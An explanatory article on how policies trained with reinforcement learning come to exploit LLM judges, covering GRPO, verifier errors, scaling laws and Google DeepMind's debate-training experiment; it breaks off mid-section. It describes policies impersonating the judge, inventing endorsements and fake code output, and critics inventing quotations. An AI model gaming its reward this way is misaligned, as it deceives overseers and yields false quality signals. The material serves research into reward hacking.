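# Keeping an AI judge reliable through a long reinforcement learning run

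## Why a judge that works at the start of training can fail later

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers. The model receives a task, writes an answer and gets a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward answers more likely. Developers apply it after a model has learned language from ordinary text, often to improve its reasoning, coding or use of tools. The model being trained is called the *policy*, and each answer it writes is a *rollout*.

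For some tasks, the reward can come from a *programmatic check*, a short program that runs unit tests on code or compares a final figure with a known answer. For many other tasks, no program can tell a good answer from a bad one, so developers use a second model, the *judge*, instead. The judge may be an ordinary language model with grading instructions or a *reward model*, which only scores answers. Every judge makes some mistakes. A long training run produces a very large number of answers and reinforces whichever kinds score well, including kinds the judge overrates. A judge that grades reliably in the first hours of a run can therefore grade badly at the end, even if the judge hasn't changed.

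### How GRPO turns scores into training pressure

Much of this training runs on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek that first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method, PPO, trains an additional network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with its siblings instead. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question (64 of them in DeepSeekMath), and a check or a judge scores each one. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* for every answer:

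advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers that score above the group mean more likely and answers that score below it less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A cap limits how far a single update can move the policy, and a penalty discourages a large KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have drifted from those of a reference model, usually the policy at the start of training.

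The policy learns only from differences in reward within a group. Adding ten points to every answer's reward would change nothing, and the policy learns nothing from a group in which all answers earn the same reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this as the reason GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than older methods. For the same reason, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) discard any group whose rewards barely differ and sample a new one when training *Sports Agent*, an Alibaba system that answers questions about sports data.

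### Tasks that a program can check only in part

Suppose a retailer asks for a report on why its sales fell last quarter. Code can recompute the size of the fall from the sales table and compare it with the figure in the report. But it cannot determine whether the report compares the right periods, accounts for seasonal changes, or draws a conclusion that the data support, so a report with the correct figure can still give the wrong explanation.

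Developers handle such tasks with a *hybrid reward*, which combines checks with a judge's scores. *DeepAnalyze* (2025), a data-science model with eight billion parameters, uses a simple one. When a task has a reference answer, half of the reward is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, and the other half is a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of the steps that led to it. Open-ended research has no reference answer, so the reward averages three parts: a score for the finished report (on soundness, readability and three further aspects), the number of working turns up to a cap of ten, and the share of those turns that succeeded. A program can count the last two, but a policy can max them out with ten trivial steps that run without error. After that, only the report score separates one answer from another.

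Other systems choose the grading method by task. Chen and colleagues use code to compare query results when a reference query exists. For open-ended analysis, they use a judge, Qwen3.7-Max, which reads the policy's queries and the data they returned. *VeriGraph* (2026), another data-analysis agent, changes its judge's instructions instead. The judge compares the agent's claims with a reference answer if there is one, and otherwise scores relevance, analytical depth and logical soundness.

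### A worked example

Suppose four rollouts answer the retailer's question (the numbers here are invented). Each rollout earns 1 point if its figure for the fall in sales is right, plus a judge's score between 0 and 1 for its method and conclusions. "True quality" is the score a faultless judge would give, which nobody sees during training.

| Stage | Rollout | Check | Judge's score | True quality | Reward | Advantage | Advantage under a faultless judge |
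|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | A | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 | +1.13 | +1.14 |
| Early | B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +0.81 | +0.85 |
| Early | C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.64 | −0.92 |
| Early | D | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.29 | −1.07 |
| Late | E | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.9 | +1.34 | −1.34 |
| Late | F | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.8 | +0.45 | +1.34 |
| Late | G | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 | −0.45 | +0.45 |
| Late | H | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 | −1.34 | −0.45 |

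Early in training, two of the four reports have the wrong number. The judge overrates rollout C by 0.3 points because its confident prose hides a weak method. This error has little effect, because C failed the check and the missing point keeps its score well below the group mean. Every advantage still has the sign it would have under a perfect judge.

Late in training, every rollout passes the check. Each reward is then 1 plus the judge's score, and the 1 cancels when the group mean is subtracted. Giving the check ten times the weight wouldn't help, because the 10 would cancel too. The remaining differences in reward come entirely from the judge's scores, including its errors. Rollout E contains a polished account of robustness tests that were never run, and the judge overrates it by 0.4 points. As a result, the worst of the four reports receives the strongest reinforcement.

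Dividing by the standard deviation makes the problem worse. In the early group, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.62, so a difference of 0.1 in the judge's score shifts the advantage by 0.16. In the late group, the standard deviation is 0.11, and the same difference shifts the advantage by 0.89, more than five times as much. Some variants of GRPO leave out the division, which removes the magnification but not the cancellation.

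A filter like the one in *Sports Agent* doesn't help here, because a judge's scores within a group nearly always differ a little, so the filter keeps the group. Harder questions help for a while, because when some answers in a group fail the check, the check influences training again until the policy masters those questions too.

### Reward hacking

Rollout E is a small case of *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its reward by exploiting errors in the reward, without doing the task better. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It compares the true reward with a proxy, the reward that training uses in its place. The pair is hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the expected proxy reward but lowers the expected true reward.

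In the paper's example, a robot cleans a house. Its owner values the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen at 1 point each, but the proxy gives a point only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 proxy point and 1 true point, while cleaning the other two rooms earns 0 proxy points and 2 true points, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. A proxy that gives a point each for the attic and the bedroom, and ignores only the kitchen, happens to be safe because it never ranks one set of rooms above another with a higher true score.

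Safe proxies of this kind are rare. Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies can act at random, as language models do, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. Any judge with real errors is therefore hackable in principle, but the theorem doesn't establish whether a given training run will reach the bad policies.

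Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze how training progresses under a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. Both the share of answers that the verifier accepts and the share of accepted answers that are wrong can change during the run. Suppose (with invented figures again) that the first share rises from 60 to 80 percent and the second from 10 to 40 percent. Reward then rises by a third, even though correct answers fall from 54 to 48 percent of all answers. They also find a feedback loop. Wrong answers contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted ones, so growth in that share favors further growth, although other forces in the same update can oppose it.

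This failure shows up as *divergence*, in which the judge's reward keeps rising while *ground truth*, the actual correctness of the answers, stays flat or falls.

### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

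A judge's scoring error consists of noise, which changes when the same judge grades the same answer again, and bias, which stays the same. A judge is biased if, for example, it consistently gives extra points for length, flattery or self-praise. Hacking is a period of training in which the average bias rises while true quality does not.

Repeated grading reduces only one of the two errors. If the judge grades an answer *k* times, the average grade is the true quality, plus the bias, plus the average of the *k* noise terms. If the noise terms are independent and center on zero, averaging divides their standard deviation by √*k*, so noise of 0.15 in a single grade falls to 0.05 in the average of nine. The bias is the same in every grade, so averaging doesn't reduce it, and rollout E would keep its extra 0.4 points however many times the judge graded it.

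Trainers repeat judgments to reduce noise. Chen and colleagues have their judge grade each open-ended analysis three times and use the share of favorable verdicts as the reward, to even out variance in the service and in output parsing. *HybridResearcher* (2026), which trains agents to combine databases with documents, takes a majority of five votes because a single verdict is often unreliable on near matches such as Charles III and Charles Emmanuel III. Both methods are sensible ways to reduce noise, but a majority vote can make bias worse. If each call is more likely than not to approve a particular wrong answer, the majority approves it even more often.

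In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of random and systematic verifier errors. They trained two small models, of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimal numbers. Because the task has exact answers, they could deliberately add errors to a perfect verifier and still measure true performance. When the verifier flipped its verdicts at random, the models learned more slowly but reached a similar final level. Systematic *false positives*, wrong answers that the verifier accepts because of some regular feature, did lasting harm.

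In one run, the verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly". The policy learned to open with that word but kept its arithmetic mostly correct, and its performance leveled off below that of a run without the verifier error. In another run, the verifier accepted any answer that contained "python". The policy learned to write imitation Python code followed by made-up output, and its true performance collapsed to near zero. The verifier made the same kind of error in both runs, but the damage depended on the habits that came with each word, because the imitation code replaced sound working while the polite opening did not.

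### Why accuracy on a test set is a poor forecast

Developers can measure a judge's accuracy on a test set, a fixed collection of answers with known grades. The result is an average over those answers, which typically come from models that never trained against this judge. Suppose a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it includes an invented citation, and one in fifty wrong answers in the test set does. The judge's *false-positive rate*, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is then 2 percent. Once the policy has learned to put an invented citation into every answer, the rate on its wrong answers is 100 percent, even though the judge's weights haven't changed.

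Egashira and colleagues saw this happen. One of their damaged verifiers accepted any answer within a certain relative error of the truth. By about step 50, its false-positive rate had risen to nearly 1, almost every rollout earned full reward, and learning stalled. They then halved the margin so that it covered only answers on one side of the truth. The new verifier made strictly fewer errors at the start of training but led to worse results, especially for the larger model, probably because the errors now all pushed in one direction.

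Earlier work on mathematics, cited by Egashira and colleagues, supports the same conclusion with less artificial evidence. In that work, language-model verifiers were more accurate than rule-based ones on a fixed dataset but produced worse policies, because the policies learned to fool them during training. The arithmetic experiment used very simple planted errors. A real judge has many weaknesses at once, so there is little reason to expect its failures to be easier to predict.

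Short trial runs can also miss a judge's flaws. Wang, Hao and colleagues planted biases in a judge of written answers, and the policy exploited them in six of eight settings, after anywhere from 68 to 478 training steps.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Researchers had often seen optimization against a learned reward go wrong before Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it carefully at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human grades would have cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters as ground truth. They had this "gold" model label pairs of answers and used the labels to train other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each of these models and scored it separately with the gold model. The reward being optimized kept rising,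 but the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The coefficient α sets the initial gain and β the rate at which errors eat into it. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1), so a smaller β postpones it. In the experiments β shrank smoothly as the reward model grew, while α hardly changed. A larger frozen judge gave the policy more room to improve, and the curve still had a peak.

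Gao and colleagues attributed most of the decline in the gold score to answers that had moved outside the range on which the reward model was competent. For instance, a reward model trained only on examples where longer answers were better will keep giving higher scores to longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping. Simple noise cannot explain the decline. If the reward were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would grow more slowly than the reward but would never fall.

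They also found that a 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same distance as a 1.2-billion-parameter one. This is only weak evidence that a more capable policy does not make a judge fail any sooner, because they compared just two sizes, both from the GPT-3 generation. They warned that their curves may not hold for models that can manipulate the reward deliberately.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used newer models than earlier work to test how much extra training data for the judge would help. The best attainable gain grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a term that increases by only about 40 percent between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the range they tested. Adding data at the outset to guard against later failure therefore brings steeply diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues selected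 among ready-made answers and did not train a policy, so applying their figure to a long reinforcement learning run is an extrapolation.

### Four practices

Trainers use four main practices to counter this decline, and can combine them in a single run. The first is choosing whether to freeze or retrain the judge. A *frozen judge* keeps the same weights throughout, so scores from the first and last days are comparable, but its errors also persist and the policy can learn to exploit them. A *retrained judge* learns between rounds from the policy's newer answers. *DeepSeekMath* warned that an old reward model may no longer be sufficient as training proceeds, and described updating it on fresh samples mixed with 10% historical data. The curve of Gao and colleagues gives an estimate that covering the same total distance *d* in *k* rounds, each with a fresh reward model, raises the final gold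 score by β d log k. This assumes that every new reward model is as good in its own region as the first one was at the start, which they did not test.

An *ensemble* pools the scores of several judges. It can reduce noise and bias, but only bias that the judges do not share. A *stronger judge*, such as a larger model or one that reasons at length before scoring, should make fewer errors at the start. It also starts out better than the policy at the task, but this *capability gap* shrinks as the policy improves.

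*Monitoring* means checking the training judge against evidence from outside the training loop, which can come from a stronger *reference judge*, human audits, or tasks with known answers. This evidence is essential because, as Moya and colleagues proved, the complete record of prompts, answers and verdicts from a run looks statistically the same whether or not the accepted answers contain errors. Their proof assumes that only the verdicts in the record bear on correctness. An expert who reads the answers provides evidence of correctness that doesn't depend on those verdicts.

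The amount of outside evidence a run needs depends on the error. Egashira and colleagues found that using the exact verifier on one training step in ten was mostly enough to rescue the runs that had leveled off. A run headed for collapse still collapsed, though slightly later, and they prevented this only by using the exact verifier on every second step.

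## A frozen judge weaker than the policy: Google DeepMind's debate experiment

A frozen judge doesn't improve during a run, so a policy that keeps learning may eventually surpass it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind deliberately created this situation in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* by training a policy on competition mathematics with a weaker model as its judge. (RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is training in which a language model supplies the reward.) The judge's reward and the policy's true accuracy diverged. When they added a critic that argues against each solution before the judge votes, accuracy rose slightly higher than it had without the critic and stayed there.

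### A judge that the policy soon overtakes

The problems resemble those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. Each has a reference answer, so a program could have supplied the whole reward. Kenton and colleagues based the reward on these answers in only one comparison run, and in the other runs used them only to measure accuracy. They trained on half the problems and kept the other half for validation.

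The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model that had completed supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller, publicly available model. When the judge solved the problems itself, it got 65.6 percent of the training problems and 66.7 percent of the validation problems right. The policy started slightly below that level, probably because the judge had finished training while the policy, though larger, was still at an early stage. The policy had more room to improve, and a small amount of reinforcement learning took it past the judge.

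The best accuracies in the experiment were between 73 and 77 percent, 6 to 11 percentage points above the judge's own accuracy. The judge was therefore weaker than the policy, but not by a large margin.

The judge reads the question and the policy's visible solution, but not its hidden reasoning. It has to decide whether the final answer is correct, regardless of the quality of the argument. This is harder than spotting a mistake, because a flawed argument can still end in the right number, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself. The judge votes eight times on each solution to reduce noise, and the reward is the share of votes that the answer is correct.

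### The Matthews correlation coefficient

Kenton and colleagues used the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC) to track how well the judge separates right answers from wrong ones. The MCC combines four counts: correct answers that the judge accepts (true positives, TP) or rejects (false negatives, FN), and wrong answers that it accepts (false positives, FP) or rejects (true negatives, TN).

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

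The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is right, 0 if the verdicts carry no information about correctness, and −1 if every verdict is wrong. Suppose a judge votes once on each of 100 answers early in a run and on another 100 late in the run (the numbers are invented).

| Stage | TP | FN | FP | TN | Average reward | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 54 | 6 | 10 | 30 | 0.64 | 84% | 0.66 |
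| Late | 69 | 1 | 24 | 6 | 0.93 | 75% | 0.33 |

For the early answers, the formula gives (54 × 30 − 10 × 6) ÷ √(64 × 60 × 40 × 36), or 1,560 ÷ 2,352, which is 0.66. For the late answers, it gives 390 ÷ 1,169, or 0.33.

The policy has improved from 60 correct answers to 70. Its reward has risen much further because the judge now accepts 80 percent of wrong answers instead of 25 percent. The judge's plain accuracy understates this failure because most late answers are correct. A judge that accepted every late answer would still be right 70 percent of the time, although its MCC would be 0 by convention.

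The MCC also falls when a judge rejects too many correct answers, which becomes common once a critic is involved. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as their sign of reward hacking. The MCC can fall while true accuracy is still rising, as in the table, but computing it requires known answers.

### What the policy learned without an opponent

In the baseline runs, the judge saw only the policy's solution. Reward kept climbing while accuracy rose to a peak and then declined, the same pattern that Gao and colleagues had measured with much older models. The judge's MCC fell steadily.

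The policy had learned to tailor its solutions to the judge. It used an authoritative tone, took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed. It also inserted comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90 percent of solutions contained such impersonation when the run was 30 percent complete, and almost all did by the 60 percent mark. Although the judge's weights did not change, its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

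One solution from late in a run answers a problem about a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The boss adds nine letters during the day, in order, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The policy assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, so it counted only the possible sets of leftovers among letters 1 to 7 and answered 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive later in the afternoon, after some of the leftover letters have been typed. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders instead of one, so the correct total is 704.

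After reaching 128, the solution continued with a long series of made-up endorsements of its logic, some attributed to the opponent and some to the judge. In the one vote that Kenton and colleagues print, the real judge repeated the faulty assumption as fact and approved the answer.

These habits carried over to problems outside the training set. In the runs with a judge, reward on validation problems stayed fairly close to reward on training problems, while the gap was much larger in the run that used reference answers. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, hacking came sooner, and the gap widened a lot in the reference-answer run but only a little with the judge. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to particular problems. If so, a policy could learn from a few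 exploitable prompts a trick that works on almost any problem.

### Adding a critic

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that know more than their supervisor. Two models argue before a judge, who may be able to follow an objection they could not have found themselves. In DeepMind's version, the policy argues both sides, using the same weights with different prompts.

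The policy first acts as the solver and writes a solution exactly as in the baseline. It then acts as the critic, reading the problem and the solution and writing a short critique. The judge reads all three and votes eight times on whether the solver's answer is correct. For example, if six of the eight votes favor the solver, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic earns 0.25. The two rewards add up to 1, so one side can gain only if the other loses. A longer version of the game gives the solver a rebuttal before the vote, and the rebuttal earns the same reward as the solution.

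For each problem, the training algorithm picks one of these turns at random. It generates the earlier turns once, samples several alternatives for the chosen turn and plays each one to the end. Only the chosen turn contributes to the update, so in the two-turn game about half of each batch trains the solver and the other half the critic.

After training, only the solver's first answer is useful. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the solutions become more accurate.

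Debate could help a frozen judge because the critic improves along with the policy. When the policy finds a trick that wins votes for a wrong answer, the critic can gain reward by exposing the error. In one example, the solver had to minimize an expression and assumed that a boundary value was attainable. The critic replied, in under 100 words, that at this value an underlying cubic equation has only one real root when it needs three. The judge checked the claim at length, agreed and rejected the solution.

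The reward shaped this behavior more than the prompts did. Kenton and colleagues tried one prompt that told the critic to confirm correct solutions and another that told it to present the strongest evidence against every solution. Both led to the same adversarial critic, which often conceded early in training but rarely did later. Training also overrode the prompt when they told the solver to give convincing wrong answers. Accuracy recovered to about its usual peak, apparently because solving the problem correctly was the easier way to win.

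### A small gain at the peak and a larger one afterwards

With a critic, the judge's MCC held up for much longer. Accuracy climbed more slowly than in the baseline, leveled off about 40 percent of the way through the run and didn't fall afterward. Kenton and colleagues compared the best accuracy under each source of reward, pooling the runs of each kind.

| Source of reward | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
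|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 0.7263 | 0.7174 |
| Judge with critic | 4 | 0.7474 | 0.7369 |
| Reference answers | 1 | 0.7730 | 0.7585 |

The run with reference answers shows roughly what a faultless judge of final answers could have achieved. Replacing the judge with those answers raised the peak by 0.0467. Adding a critic raised it by 0.0211. The share of the gap that debate recovered is therefore

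(0.7474 − 0.7263) ÷ (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 ÷ 0.0467 = 0.45

This 45 percent is a ratio of two small differences, so modest errors change it a lot. The share would be 23 percent if debate's true peak were at the lower end of its interval, and 66 percent if the peak with reference answers were at the lower end of its interval. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87 percent probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

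Stability after the peak matters more in practice. Kenton and colleagues used the reference answers to find each peak, so the baseline ends at 0.7263 only if someone stops training at the right moment. On a task without known answers, a trainer can't tell when to stop, and has good reason to continue while reward is still rising.

Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate for debate to a quarter of its baseline value to keep the two-player game stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The three baseline runs differ only in their random seeds and all used the higher rate, so some of the delay in hacking may simply reflect smaller updates. But slower training alone would not obviously raise the peak, since on the curve of Gao and colleagues a slower policy reaches the same peak later. The solver still took shortcuts under debate, but late in training it did not show the baseline's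 hacking behaviors, such as impersonation.

Several simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster hacking, because the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. Asking the policy to number its steps and keep them short produced a lower peak and a quick decline. In preliminary trials, a critic that did not train alongside the solver performed about the same as the baseline or worse.

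### Weakening the judge further

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than fifty words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems on its own. The baseline policy hacked this judge sooner. The change lowered the judge's ability and also widened the policy's lead over it, so this test alone can't show which of the two determines how soon the policy hacks the judge.

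A critique helped the weakened judge, and adding a rebuttal helped it more, bringing its accuracy close to what the ordinary judge reached with a critique alone. In preliminary trials, one critique had been enough to maintain the ordinary judge's performance, and adding a rebuttal had made no difference.

The arguments behind this result were often poor. The critic invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. The solver's rebuttals used bold type, capital letters and accusations. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw a rebuttal, and the solver's first answers improved. If only those answers matter, the game worked, though not in the way its designers had hoped.

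The weakened judge with a rebuttal had a lower MCC throughout than the ordinary judge with a critique, but both judges' MCCs declined at a similar rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that how fast MCC declines may matter more for sustained accuracy than its absolute level, though a lower level does slow learning.

### Critics hack judges too

The main limitation is that the critic, like the solver, earns reward by persuading the judge and can do so dishonestly. In preliminary runs without a length limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favor longer text. Accuracy then collapsed. One likely reason is that a solver that nearly always loses gets almost the same low reward for every answer, which leaves few differences to learn from.

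Kenton and colleagues solved this by capping critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and reducing the reward for longer ones. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three caps gave similar accuracy, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the game. Kenton and colleagues expect players in debate training to hack the judge unless something restrains them.

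The cap limits sound objections as much as empty ones. An error in a competition problem can often be explained in a hundred words, but an error in a long research report, or in an agent's work that runs to millions of tokens, may need many more. A trainer without known answers could notice a critic that wins every time. Choosing a cap that stops the bluffing but leaves room for real objections would be harder, because the trainer would judge that balance mainly by the accuracy of the solutions, which can't be checked without known answers.

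A separate test suggests that the judge was a bottleneck. Kenton and colleagues froze the solver and trained only the critic, this time with the reference answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. The policy could often tell whether a solution was right, but had trouble convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its first assessment too rarely.

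### Other experiments with debate

Evidence that debate training works at all is fairly recent. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained debaters and raised a judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points on questions about long texts. An earlier attempt to train debaters had brought no significant gain. The debaters in the 2024 experiment had to defend assigned answers, so it measured the judge's verdicts and could not show whether a policy learned to give better answers of its own.

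Wells and colleagues (2026) did measure this, in a concurrent experiment similar in design to DeepMind's. They trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, on mathematics problems with a much smaller model as judge. The solver became more accurate and did better than without a critic. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In a longer version of the game, the critic at first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. A stronger judge showed the same trend, more gradually.

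Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen3-30B had almost mastered these problems before training began. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, which weakened it artificially. That may explain part of the difference, but DeepMind's uncapped critics came to dominate their judge too. Both experiments are evidence that an unrestrained critic is likely to exploit a weak judge.

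Solutions could improve while the judge got worse at grading them, probably because harsh critiques lowered every solution's score by a similar amount and the better ones still scored higher. Wrongly rejecting good answers is therefore often less damaging than wrongly accepting bad ones, which rewards the policy for producing them.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that critics mainly reduce false positives, the more harmful error. They tested how accurately weak judges label stronger models' answers to programming problems and visual logic puzzles, without training any models. A critic helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, it cut the judge's false-positive rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and left the rate of wrongly rejected answers roughly unchanged. Rebuttals made no measurable difference.

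In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to summarize the critique instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern matters for long training runs. The critic's advantage should grow as the policy improves, but nothing similar should make a frozen judge check claims more often, and critics that learn to bluff may make it check less.

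Whether the critic needs training is less clear. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, approximated training by sampling many solutions and favoring those the judge scored highest. On programming problems, stronger selection lowered accuracy, and adding a critique reversed the loss. Selecting the most effective critiques as well brought no measurable benefit. A rebuttal helped on programming problems and logic puzzles but hurt on formal proofs.

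This seems to conflict with DeepMind's finding that untrained critics were no better than the baseline. A difference in the amount of optimization may explain the conflict. A frozen critic and a frozen judge are still a fixed source of reward, and a policy trained against them for long enough can learn to satisfy both. Arcadia Alignment chose among at most 20 solutions for each of 28 questions, and acknowledges that a trained critic might become useful under stronger optimization.

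Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small Llama models in a more elaborate form of debate and saw no reliable improvement. But one of the two players barely changed during training, so the result is weak evidence about debate between models that do learn.

### Is every fixed judge eventually exploited?

Brown-Cohen and Kenton hypothesize that strong optimization will find and exploit the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training process prevents it. In their experiments, debate prevented this exploitation.

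The experiments support part of this. Every policy that trained directly on the judge's verdicts learned to hack the judge, including all three baseline seeds and the runs with the weakened judge, the smaller training set and the two alternative grading formats. But all of these runs used the same judge model, at full or reduced strength, on one kind of problem. The policy overtook that model early, so none of the runs tested a judge that stays well ahead of the policy. They therefore don't establish the words "however intelligent", which the theorem of Skalse and colleagues supports only in principle.

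The debate runs also show that a judge with fixed weights doesn't necessarily fail early. The same frozen model that collapsed in the baseline remained useful when it read critiques, though its MCC still declined slowly. Kenton and colleagues report progress as a share of the run, so their result doesn't tell us how many steps such a judge will last. Matches between earlier and later versions of the players suggest that both players had largely stopped improving by 40 percent of the run. Much of the judge's later stability may therefore come from the policy no longer learning much. The policy's accuracy stopped 2.6 points below that of the run with reference answers, and Kenton and colleagues don't know why.

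Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect debate to scale better than retraining the judge during the run, because the policy helps the judge more as it improves. Their experiment can't test that, since it used only one policy, with a lead of about eight points over the judge. They also did not test tasks without clear answers, where a plausible but empty objection is harder to dismiss than in mathematics. For such tasks, they suggest training with smaller models and using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, in place of ground truth.

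## Does the judge's ability or its lead over the policy matter more?

Kenton and colleagues describe hacking as a problem that "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Their test with a weakened judge did not establish whether the policy's lead or the judge's low ability caused the problem.

If a judge's reliability depends mainly on its lead over the policy, every gain in the policy's skill during a long run brings the judge closer to failure. A trainer can choose a good judge at the start and worry less about how far the policy will progress if the judge's own ability matters more. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate these possibilities by pairing two small policies with judges of several sizes and families.

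### The gap account and the judge account

Under the *gap account*, the capability gap between judge and policy determines how soon and how thoroughly the policy hacks the judge. A weak judge grading a very weak policy should stay reliable as long as a strong judge grading a fairly strong one, provided the gap is the same. Under the *judge account*, the judge's own ability determines both, so the strong judge should stay reliable longer. Testing which account is right requires comparing judge-policy pairs with similar gaps but judges of different ability.

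Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, give the idea of a gap a mathematical form. They treat oversight as a contest between an overseer and a model that tries to get past it. Each has an Elo rating, the scale used in chess, for its skill in that role. The overseer's probability of winning is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((model's rating − overseer's rating) ÷ 400))

The overseer wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 24 percent of the time when it is 200 points behind, and 9 percent when it is 400 points behind.

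These ratings measure skill at one game, which can rise faster or more slowly than general ability. Engels and colleagues assume that a model's rating in a role rises in a straight line with its general ability, between a floor where it is too weak to play and a ceiling where extra ability no longer helps. If the overseer's line and the overseen model's line have the same slope, only the gap in general ability affects the outcome, as in the gap account. If the overseen model's line is flat, only the overseer's general ability affects it, as in the judge account.

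General ability sometimes helps the judge more than the model it judges, and sometimes less. In debates about factual questions, Engels and colleagues found that the judge's rating rose with general ability while the debaters' rating stayed flat, which they expected because the debaters argue against each other. When one model hid a backdoor in a program and another inspected the code, general ability helped the hider more than the inspector. Whether the judge's ability or its lead matters more may therefore depend on the task. But Engels and colleagues prompted existing models to play these roles without training them, so they didn't measure what happens during a reinforcement learning run.

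### Twelve pairings on grade-school mathematics

Wang used GRPO to train two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. At the start, they solved 33 and 61 percent of 200 held-out problems, respectively. The eight frozen judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Four graded both policies, three graded only the smaller one and one graded only the larger, which makes 12 pairings with two to four runs each.

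The judge sees a problem and a solution, but not the reference answer, and answers Yes or No to whether the final answer is correct. It doesn't reason first. The reward depends on how strongly it favors Yes.

Wang measured each judge's ability by its *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a judge that always ranks correct answers higher has an AUC of 1. Wang defined the capability gap as

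gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* ÷ (1 − *x*))

For the 0.5B policy and the 3B Qwen judge, the AUC is 0.844 and the accuracy is 0.33, so the gap in log-odds is 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40.

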